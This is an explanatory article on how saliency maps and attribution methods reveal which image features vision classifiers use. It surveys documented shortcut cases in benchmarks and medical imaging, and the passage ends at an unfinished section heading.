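# Why vision models rely on image features people overlook, and how to check what a model has learned

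## What does a saliency map show about an image classifier?

An image classifier is a computer model that gives an image a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "sparrow", and predicts the class with the highest score. A saliency map marks how much each region of the image supposedly mattered to the model's output, usually with colour laid over the original image. Researchers compute these maps because a modern classifier is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why it made a prediction just by looking at those numbers.

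A saliency map can surprise people when a classifier labels an animal correctly but the map highlights its eyes, rather than the bird's beak or cat's ears they expected. In August 2025, Hacker News user bc569a80a344f9c described a home-made cat-and-dog classifier that ended up "basically only looking at eyes". The user's explanation was that enough cats in the training photographs had visible, open eyes, and that a vertical slit pupil is an excellent sign of a cat. This anecdote came without images or measurements, but it is a useful example because the surprise could come from any of three separate things: what the model uses, what the map shows or what a person expected.

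### How a classifier comes to use a feature

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each layer of the network combines the numbers from the layer before it, using weights that training has set, and the last layer puts out one raw score per class. This raw score is the logit, written here as $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

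$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

Saliency maps are usually computed from a class's logit, its score before the softmax, rather than from its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit to generate typical images of a class, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

A feature is a property of the image that a model can detect and use, such as a slit pupil, a texture or a background colour. Models learn these features during training rather than having programmers write them in. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined which image patches most strongly activated the units of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The second layer responded to corners and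 edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects.

During training, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to make that label more probable. The label is the only guidance, and it doesn't indicate which features of the image to use. If pupils distinguish the cats in the training photographs as reliably as ears do, a network that uses pupils can reach the same accuracy.

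### Four ways to compute a map

A procedure that computes a saliency map is an attribution method. Four of them cover most of what a reader will meet.

The oldest and simplest is the input gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced for networks of this kind. Run the image through the network, pick a class, and then work backwards through the layers to find how fast that class's logit would change if each pixel value changed a little. For each pixel $(i,j)$, take the size of that rate, ignoring its sign, and keep the largest value among the three colour channels $k$:

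$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

The bright pixels in a saliency map are those where a tiny change would most affect the classifier's score. Computing the map takes one backward pass, and it applies to tiny changes from the current image.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, needs a second image for comparison. This baseline $x'$ is usually a black picture, standing for the absence of any object. The procedure fades from the baseline to the photograph in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average for each pixel value by the total amount that value changed along the way:

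$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough. The values over all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, the difference between the score for this photograph and the score for the baseline. If the baseline is black, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the photograph is pure black, so those pixels get a value of zero however the network uses them. A fully black pupil therefore stays dark on the map, and only the iris around it can light up.

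Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer (a layer that still keeps track of position in the image) holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, and each grid $A^k$ records where one learned feature is present. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of a grid and averages over the grid's $Z$ cells to get a single weight for that feature. It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

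$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The map shows where the image contains features that, on average, raise the chosen class's logit. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained a map covering the cat when they chose the cat class and a map covering the dog when they chose the dog class. The maps are blurry because, in the networks they used, each had 14 by 14 cells before enlargement, so a small eye can fall inside a single cell.

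Occlusion uses no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of the image with a grey square, ran the network again, noted the new output, and slid the square on to the next position. For a patch $R$ the map value is the drop in score:

$$O_c(R) = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } R \text{ covered})$$

Occlusion measures how much a class's score falls when a grey square covers one patch of the image. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the class probability, but the logit works the same way. In one of their photographs, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the most probable label was "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face. Bau's *Salience Maps* (2024) lists two drawbacks of occlusion: it takes hundreds of runs per image, and the choice of a grey square over a blur or a circle is arbitrary.

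### One eye signal, two correct answers

A small example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Suppose a network has an internal signal $e$ for the strength of the eye evidence, and the score for "cat" is $\min(1, e)$. The score rises with $e$ until $e$ reaches 1, then stays flat. In this photograph, $e = 2$.

Increasing $e$ from 2 to 2.01 leaves the score at 1. The gradient is therefore 0, so the eyes are dark in an input-gradient map, and also in a Grad-CAM map if it is computed from the grid that carries $e$. Removing the eyes reduces $e$ to 0 and the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives the eyes a value of 1. Integrated gradients also gives them a value of 1 if the baseline has $e = 0$. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, which is multiplied by the total change of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues use this same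 function, written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, to argue that plain gradients fail a basic requirement, because a feature can change the prediction and still receive no credit. The zero gradient is correct for small changes to $e$, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the eyes.

Occlusion can miss the eyes too. If each eye adds 1 to the signal $e$, covering either eye alone lowers $e$ from 2 to 1 but leaves the score at 1. A square big enough for only one eye therefore doesn't change the score at either position, although covering both eyes lowers it to 0. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* shows this weakness in a classifier that had learned to recognise cats by a watermark in the corner of the photographs. Covering one large box revealed the classifier's reliance on the watermark, but covering the boxes of a finer grid one at a time did not.

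Saliency methods disagree in the same way on real networks. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the regions in the same order and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. This is weak agreement, though they counted it in Grad-CAM's favour because the earlier methods they tested scored between 0.168 and 0.220. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, because each depends on a prior choice about what the absence of a feature means or what to compare the image with. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how much the prediction would change if somebody altered the feature, and note that gradient-based methods measure causal effect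 only under assumptions that users rarely state.

### The map shows where, and leaves open what

Even a saliency map that highlights the right pixels shows only where they are. A highlight on a cat's eye could mean that the classifier uses the shape of the pupil, the colour of the iris, the contrast between the two, the outline of the lids or a reflection of the flash. The Hacker News user named the slit pupil, which is a reasonable guess, but the user based the choice of feature on knowledge of cats, not on the map.

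*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that sorted portraits by age. Ordinary saliency maps highlighted the eye region for three different predictions. The researchers then traced which internal units had contributed to each prediction and looked up the images that made most use of those units. The features differed even though the maps had highlighted the same region: large irises and round eyes for ages 3–7; more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for 25–32; and wrinkles around the eyes and on the lids, along with a large nose, for 60 and over. These descriptions are the researchers' own readings of example images, so they also involve some guesswork.

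They found the same ambiguity with birds. A map for a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlighted the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but did not show whether colour or shape had mattered. In their bird classifier, the maps highlighted the head or upper body almost regardless of species, so a highlight there shows little about how the network distinguishes species.

A saliency map that shows only where the important pixels are can also give people false confidence in a classifier. Google PAIR built a cat–dog classifier that relied on the animal's colour, but its maps highlighted the face and body, as people would want. According to *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), many visual explanation methods still struggle to connect important pixels with meaningful concepts.

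### Eyes compared with what?

"Why did the model predict cat?" is an incomplete question, because the answer depends on the alternative. Suppose the eye signal adds 3 to the logit for cat, 3 to the logit for lynx and nothing to the logit for dog. The eyes then do a great deal to separate cat from dog and nothing at all to separate cat from lynx, for which the network would need something else, such as the tufts on a lynx's ears. A map of the cat logit alone is the same in both cases. To bring the rival in, one can compute the map for the difference between two logits:

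$$D(x) = S_{\text{cat}}(x) - S_{\text{lynx}}(x)$$

Whatever pushes both logits up equally then cancels out.

Pazzani, Feghahati and colleagues (2018) did this with birds in *Explaining Contrasting Categories*. Their network correctly identified a cerulean warbler, with the black-throated blue warbler as its second choice. They started the backward pass with +1 for the first species and −1 for the second, and the resulting map highlighted the eye and throat, among other regions. Without the −1, the map highlighted neither. The paper also reports a pilot study that tracked the gaze of four experienced birdwatchers. One of them concentrated on the wing when choosing between two towhees, and on the area around the eye and bill when choosing between two grebes. Four people are too few to prove much, as the researchers acknowledge, but the result suggests that human expectations also depend on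 the contrast. A viewer who expects the map to highlight a beak may be considering different alternatives from the classifier's.

Later methods build the contrast between classes into the map. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to answer "Why P, rather than Q?" *CASE* (2025) takes the classes that a network most often confuses with the predicted one and removes the component of the gradient that lies along their shared average direction. The relevant features also depend on how fine the distinction is. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), Elisha, Cohen and colleagues point out that fur texture may explain why an image is a husky and not a shih-tzu, but be irrelevant to why it is a dog and not a cat. In their view, the field has no consensus on what saliency maps are for. The home-made classifier had only two classes, so its highlights on the eyes concern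 only the distinction between cats and dogs. A classifier with a thousand classes might well rely less on the eyes.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A saliency map can be judged by two standards, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished in 2020. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model uses, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. A viewer who wants to call a map bad because a highlight looks odd is judging its plausibility. In the running example, a map with bright ears would have pleased the viewer, but it would have been unfaithful if the network depended on the eyes. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from Jacovi and Goldberg. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would be a description of the entire model, which nobody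 could read.

It is easy to judge by eye whether a saliency map is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, includes a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a well-known network classified as a greyhound. The Grad-CAM map highlighted only the area of the book. This explanation is clearly implausible, but we can't tell whether the network used the book or the map was wrong, because there is no record of the network's true reasons to check the map against.

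A network can learn to produce more plausible saliency maps without much change in how it classifies. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to recognise items of clothing pasted onto unrelated photographs, and added misleading cues such as a coloured square in the corner. Training procedures that penalised maps for highlighting areas outside the clothing raised the maps' measured plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Procedures that instead used the clothing's outlines to alter the training images, for instance by showing the clothing alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

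### Four readings of a highlight on the eyes

A bright patch over the eyes is compatible with four different states of affairs.

A saliency map may reflect the attribution method rather than the model. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau show that most methods in the Grad-CAM family can assign importance to parts of an image that the model cannot use.

A viewer can also be right about the region the network uses but wrong about which property of it matters. For example, the network may rely on iris colour or contrast in the eye pixels, while the viewer concludes that it relies on the slit pupil. Such a network could fail on a cat with normal slit pupils but unusually coloured eyes.

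The eyes may also be one of several interchangeable cues. If the score is $\min(1, e + r)$, with an eye signal $e$ and an ear signal $r$ both equal to 1, the network uses the eyes, but the score would still be 1 without them. Achtibat and colleagues found a similar case in a network that recognised safes. Its map highlighted a watermark across the photograph, so the researchers took the 20 internal filters that contributed most in that area and switched them off one after another. The watermark filters had contributed to the prediction, but the network still recognised the safe without them.

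Finally, the model may rely on the eyes in the strict sense, meaning that its prediction changes when they are hidden or altered and no other cue makes up for them. The degree of reliance is how much the output changes. The Hacker News user took the maps to show this kind of reliance. If the user was right, the classifier should have had trouble with sleeping cats, but the post mentions no such test.

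## Which unexpected features have vision models been found to use, and were they faults?

A classifier that tells cats from dogs by their pupils is not necessarily faulty. If pupils also distinguish the animals in new photographs, the classifier has learned a real difference that its maker hadn't thought of. But if the difference comes only from how someone chose the training photographs, the classifier will fail once the photographs change. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails under other conditions is called a shortcut.

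Researchers can't distinguish these cases by ordinary test accuracy, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and share its quirks. They therefore either test the model on images from another source, such as a different hospital, or make a test set in which the feature is not correlated with the label. If performance collapses, the feature was a fault, but if it holds, the feature may be a real sign of the label that people had overlooked.

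*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recounts the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans had learned to respond to subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions, and could not answer when he could not see their faces. Researchers now use the term "Clever Hans" for models that rely on an unintended cue.

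### Parts of the animal that people overlook

The claim that a home-made classifier used cats' eyes comes only from a forum anecdote. bc569a80a344f9c reported neither test, so both the reliance on eyes and the slit-pupil explanation are unconfirmed.

If the explanation is right, the classifier is using good evidence for any collection of cats and dogs, because dogs don't have vertical slit pupils. But a cat's pupils widen until they are nearly round in dim light, and they are hidden when it sleeps. On photographs taken at night, the classifier might call many cats dogs, though it would have no new reason to call a dog a cat. It would also go wrong on foxes, which have slit pupils too. Whether relying on the eyes is a fault therefore depends on the photographs the classifier is used on, and nobody has reported testing it on night photographs, sleeping cats or foxes.

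### Things beside the object

The horse tag is a much clearer fault. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns small patches of the image into a long list of statistics and computes a weighted sum. They were practically equal on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with a horse above those without one, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

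Lapuschkin and colleagues made saliency maps for both models using layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags when the benchmark was set up.

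To confirm what the map suggested, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. Relying on the tag led to errors once it was separated from horses, so it was a shortcut.

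The tag can't explain the whole score, because four-fifths of the horse photographs didn't have one. In many of those, the classifier relied on the hurdles at show-jumping events. It also recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

The neural network also had a fault, which the researchers missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. They found it when they used a program to group the maps by similarity. The groups for aeroplanes showed that the network was using the padding, the strips of repeated border pixels that make each photograph square. These strips are usually plain blue in photographs of aeroplanes. Changing the kind of padding strongly affected the network's output.

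In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for such features on a larger scale. They chose 232 ImageNet classes and, for each class, the five units in a network's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class's logit on average. For each of these 1,160 features, five online workers saw the images that activated the unit most, with the active region highlighted, and versions in which the pattern that activated the unit was amplified. The workers judged whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 features lay outside the main object, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one such feature.

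These judgements concerned one network, specially trained to make its units easier to interpret. To measure how much ordinary networks rely on the same image regions, Singla and Feizi added random noise to those regions in 65 photographs per class. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell by 42 percentage points on band aids when the noise was on the fingers, by 46 points on space bars when it was on the neighbouring keys, and by 32 points on plates when it was on the food. For drakes, noise on any of the regions outside the bird reduced accuracy by more than 40 points, whereas noise on any region of the bird reduced it by less than 5.

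This shows that the model relies on the feature, but not that doing so is a fault. Singla and Feizi call a feature spurious if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it. The keys around a space bar are spurious in this sense, but almost every keyboard has them, so a classifier that uses them will rarely be wrong. Fingers are a riskier sign of a band aid, because band aids also come in boxes and go on knees. Measuring that risk would require testing the classifier on photographs of band aids without fingers and of fingers without band aids. Singla and Feizi cite an earlier classifier that did fail when the correlation no longer held. It was trained mostly on cows in green pastures and failed to recognise cows on beaches.

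### Hospital markers in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to see what such networks learned. The positive examples were 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites, and the negative examples came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

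The networks performed well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did worse on images from the original sources, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from one region. DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models generalised no better, so the networks' complexity wasn't the cause. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so it wasn't due to infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

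Saliency maps suggested that the networks sometimes used the lungs, but also frequently used arrows, the edges of the image, and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is left or right. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Since any cut-and-paste might disturb a network, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, although their place in the image reflects only how the patient was positioned.

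Other medical classifiers have similar faults. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs and pen marks next to skin lesions. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so it appears after a doctor has already made the diagnosis. In experiments on two public X-ray collections, performance fell when the researchers left out images with drains, and patients without drains are the ones who most need a classifier's help.

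More recent work tries to find such cues in the data itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023) describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in image sharpness or contrast. The networks found both differences between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result applies only to the cue tested, since a sharpness detector can't find a laterality marker. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents a broader set of automatic checks for X-ray collections. It names shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

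### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks can also classify images with high confidence from scattered pixels that, unlike a copyright tag, have no recognizable meaning to people. They call this overinterpretation.

Their method looks for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels $S$ that is enough for the network to keep its answer. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives class $c$ for image $x$, and let $x_S$ be the same image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the average value over all images. The subset must satisfy

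$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 0.99. To find the subset, the program hides each pixel in turn, works out which one lowers the confidence least, and removes it permanently. It repeats this until no pixels are left. It then restores pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches $\tau$. An image of 32 by 32 pixels takes about half a million runs of the network. For larger images, Carter and colleagues used the gradient to choose many pixels to remove at once.

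On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels (about 50) to reach 99% confidence. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the borders rather than on the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

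Four people who tried to classify CIFAR-10 images from 5% of the pixels were right 19.2% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% right on the full images.

A mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence on it may be meaningless. To address this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the 5% subsets alone. One type of network reached 94.96% accuracy on the matching subsets of the test images, compared with 95.17% for the same type trained and tested on full images. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, it reached only 51.27%. The selected pixels therefore carry information that generalises to new images from the benchmark.

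However, some of that information may come from the selection itself. The program chose the pixels that best supported the first network's answer, so their positions could reveal that answer even if their colours did not. The comparison with random pixels does not rule this out, because the positions of random pixels can't reveal the answer in this way. Networks can also apparently reach the same answers from quite different pixels. One network classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified those subsets with only 25.8% accuracy.

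These patterns are less clearly a fault than the horse tag. They hold for new images from the same benchmark, so they are not accidents of the training set. They also held on a version of the test images with added noise, blur and other damage, where networks trained on full images and on subsets both scored about 75%. But those are still the same photographs, so any patterns that come from how they were collected would remain. The ImageNet examples are easier to judge, because a network that relies on bamboo to recognize pandas may miss one in a bare enclosure.

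### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye doctors can't tell from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, whether the patient is male or female, but a neural network can. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained one on almost 1.8 million photographs, and it reached an AUC of 0.97. The AUC here is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen man than to a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

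The signal also exists in photographs from elsewhere. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a network trained on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a British health study. It identified sex correctly in 86.5% of new photographs from the same study and 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Disease seems to explain much of the drop, since accuracy at the hospital was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit where vision is sharpest. A later model, described in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024), reached an AUC of 0.93 for both left and right eyes.

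None of this shows what the difference is. Poplin and colleagues' maps mostly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but the model could have been using a highlighted vessel's width, colour or branching. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used such maps only as a source of ideas, which they then tested by measuring retinas.

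First, they trained a network to predict sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.658 on test images from a public collection and 0.728 on those from a hospital in Vancouver. These scores are modest, but a network trained with the sex labels shuffled did no better than chance.

Second, they looked at saliency maps and photographs altered to make the network's "male" or "female" output as strong as possible. The maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. The altered "male" images gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. The researchers used these observations to form 14 specific hypotheses, for example that men's retinal vessels have more branches.

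Third, they measured all 14 properties in 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly between men and women in the expected direction. Fourth, they measured those nine in another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of comparisons, and five were significant again. The table gives effect sizes for these five and for one that was not. An effect size of 1 means that the averages for men and women differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

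| Difference in men's eyes | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More points where vessels meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel area in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
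| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |

Every effect shrank in the second sample. This often happens when researchers select the largest differences from a small sample, because some of those differences are partly due to chance. Without the second sample, the larger optic disc would have looked like one of the stronger findings. The confirmed differences are also small. With an effect size of 0.27, a randomly chosen man has more vessel branches than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time.

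People could nevertheless learn to use them. Twenty-six ophthalmologists saw pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and picked the man's 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training on the new features, they scored 65.9%. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal photographs improved from 52.0% to 66.2%. The training included 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown, so some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the features.

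This is the best-documented discovery among these cases, but the five differences between men's and women's eyes still need confirmation elsewhere, because the photographs for the third and fourth steps came from the same Vancouver hospital as some of the training images. The measurements also don't establish whether the network uses those differences. To find out, somebody would have to change the vessels in a photograph and see whether the network's output changes.

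Later studies of retinal images have mostly relied on maps without testing them further. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), which covers patients with retinal damage from diabetes, maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The paper offers this as a hypothesis. *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes* (2026), a review, notes that several studies never formally checked whether the highlighted regions contained meaningful damage to small vessels. A sensible-looking map is not enough evidence of what a model has learned, because, as *Learning from small data* (2023) reports, networks that got a patient's sex wrong often still produced anatomically sensible maps for the correct sex.

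### Race in X-rays

The maps gave Delavari and colleagues a starting point, but they didn't help Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), who describe in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* how they trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. Radiologists generally assume this is almost impossible. On chest X-rays, the networks recognised Black patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from other collections, so the signal isn't specific to one hospital.

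The researchers first tested whether known differences between groups could explain how the models predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and disease labels with at most 0.61. Even a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. When the researchers removed the brightest parts of the X-rays to take out information about bone density, the AUC was still about 0.95. However, a network trained on data with equal rates of disease across groups had an AUC of 0.75, so disease may contribute something.

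They then tried to find where in the image the signal was:

- **Fine and coarse detail.** Networks performed well on images filtered to keep only broad shapes, and on images filtered to keep only fine detail. Some of the latter were so degraded that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.
- **Resolution.** The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and was still better than chance at 4 by 4.
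- **Lungs.** Images of the lungs alone and images of everything except the lungs both allowed predictions, though neither worked as well as the whole image.
- **Patches.** With the image divided into a grid of nine squares, removing any one square made little difference. In most cases, one square alone was almost as good as the full picture.
- **Saliency maps.** Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher.

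Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the features responsible. The results suggest that the signal is repeated in many parts of the image, in which case a method that marks important places would reveal little. Singla and Feizi likewise acknowledge that their approach may miss signals, such as race or gender, that have no particular location.

The finding doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes similar experiments with ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex worked at other institutions, but predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well to those institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that are more common in some groups of patients than in others.

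### A real signal can still be a shortcut

Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the label. Patient sex is the right answer for a network that predicts sex, but it would be a shortcut for one meant to detect COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a test on outside data can miss this kind of shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from both sources. If men made up more of the positive cases in both, a COVID-19 classifier could rely on sex and still score well on the outside data. A good score there therefore doesn't rule out a fault, although a drop in performance is strong evidence of one.

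In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) instead breaks the correlation for age and sex in six foundation models, large networks whose internal features other researchers reuse for tasks such as diagnosis. The models turn each image into a long list of numbers, and a simple classifier predicts disease from that list. Sharma removed the components of the list that best separated older from younger patients and men from women, then retrained the classifier. Its AUC fell in all 12 combinations of model and disease dataset.

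This drop has two possible explanations. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, is more common in older people, so the classifier may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased. But ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, so removing the signs of age may also have removed signs of the disease. To separate the two explanations, Sharma paired each patient with glaucoma with a healthy patient of similar age, and of the same sex where there were enough patients. Age no longer predicts the diagnosis in these pairs, but signs of the disease still do.

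The same design would help with the cat-and-dog classifier. If more cats than dogs in the training photographs had open eyes, visible eyes would suggest a cat regardless of pupil shape. Pairing cats and dogs whose eyes are equally visible would remove that cue but keep the slit pupil as one.

In the medical images, matching removed essentially all of the loss. On PAPILA, a small glaucoma dataset, removing age and sex information had lowered AUC by up to 0.09, but it caused no detectable loss in 79 pairs matched by age. For an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, a small loss remained after matching by age and disappeared after matching by sex as well. A researcher who matched only by age would have mistaken that shortcut for biology. The classifiers had also learned real signs of glaucoma, since they still reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched PAPILA eyes, where age and sex alone were no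 better than guessing.

Sharma checked that the test could detect a genuine overlap by adding artificial ones to the data. It could, but one of the weaker ones produced a loss of only 0.004 AUC, below the 0.005 that Sharma treats as the smallest reliable result. The test could therefore have missed a small amount of real biological signal.

Further training can also strengthen a shortcut without changing the overall score. When Sharma trained one of the models further on PAPILA, its AUC stayed the same, but its glaucoma scores tracked age in healthy eyes almost twice as strongly. Older patients with healthy eyes would then be more likely to get a false alarm.

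## How different are the features that models and people rely on?

Researchers found most of the unexpected features described so far by studying one model at a time, and they are more likely to publish surprising cases. These cases don't show how much models and people differ in general. To measure that, researchers show both the same images. Some compare maps of the image regions that matter to each, while others remove one kind of cue, such as texture, and measure how much accuracy each loses. The two approaches give conflicting results on whether newer networks have become more or less like people.

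### Collecting maps from people

Researchers can't compute a gradient for a person, so maps of the image regions people rely on have to come from behaviour. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) collected these maps for ImageNet through an online game called ClickMe. Players saw a photograph labelled with its category and painted over the parts most informative for recognising the object. A neural network received only the painted parts, slightly enlarged, and classified the object. The round ended when the network classified it correctly or after seven seconds, and players earned more points for faster successes.

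The game's 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. They nearly always painted the faces of animals, even those of snakes, which aren't prominent. On inanimate objects, they favoured the front and distinctive parts such as engines, cockpits and wheels.

The parts of an image that people paint may differ from the parts they use, so Linsley and colleagues tested whether the painted parts were enough for recognition. They asked 120 people to decide within about half a second whether a photograph contained an animal, and varied how much of it was visible. When the researchers used ClickMe maps to choose which parts to reveal, people reached their best performance with 40% of the important region visible, which was 6% of all pixels. When the researchers instead used maps of what catches people's attention when they have no task, people reached that level only with the full image.

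The painted parts are therefore enough for people to spot an animal quickly. The experiment doesn't show that people need them, since someone might recognise a cat by its body when its face is hidden. Players also had a reason to paint what helped the network rather than what they used themselves. This influence was probably small, because the maps correlated strongly with those from an earlier version of the game in which both partners were human.

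### More accurate networks, less human maps

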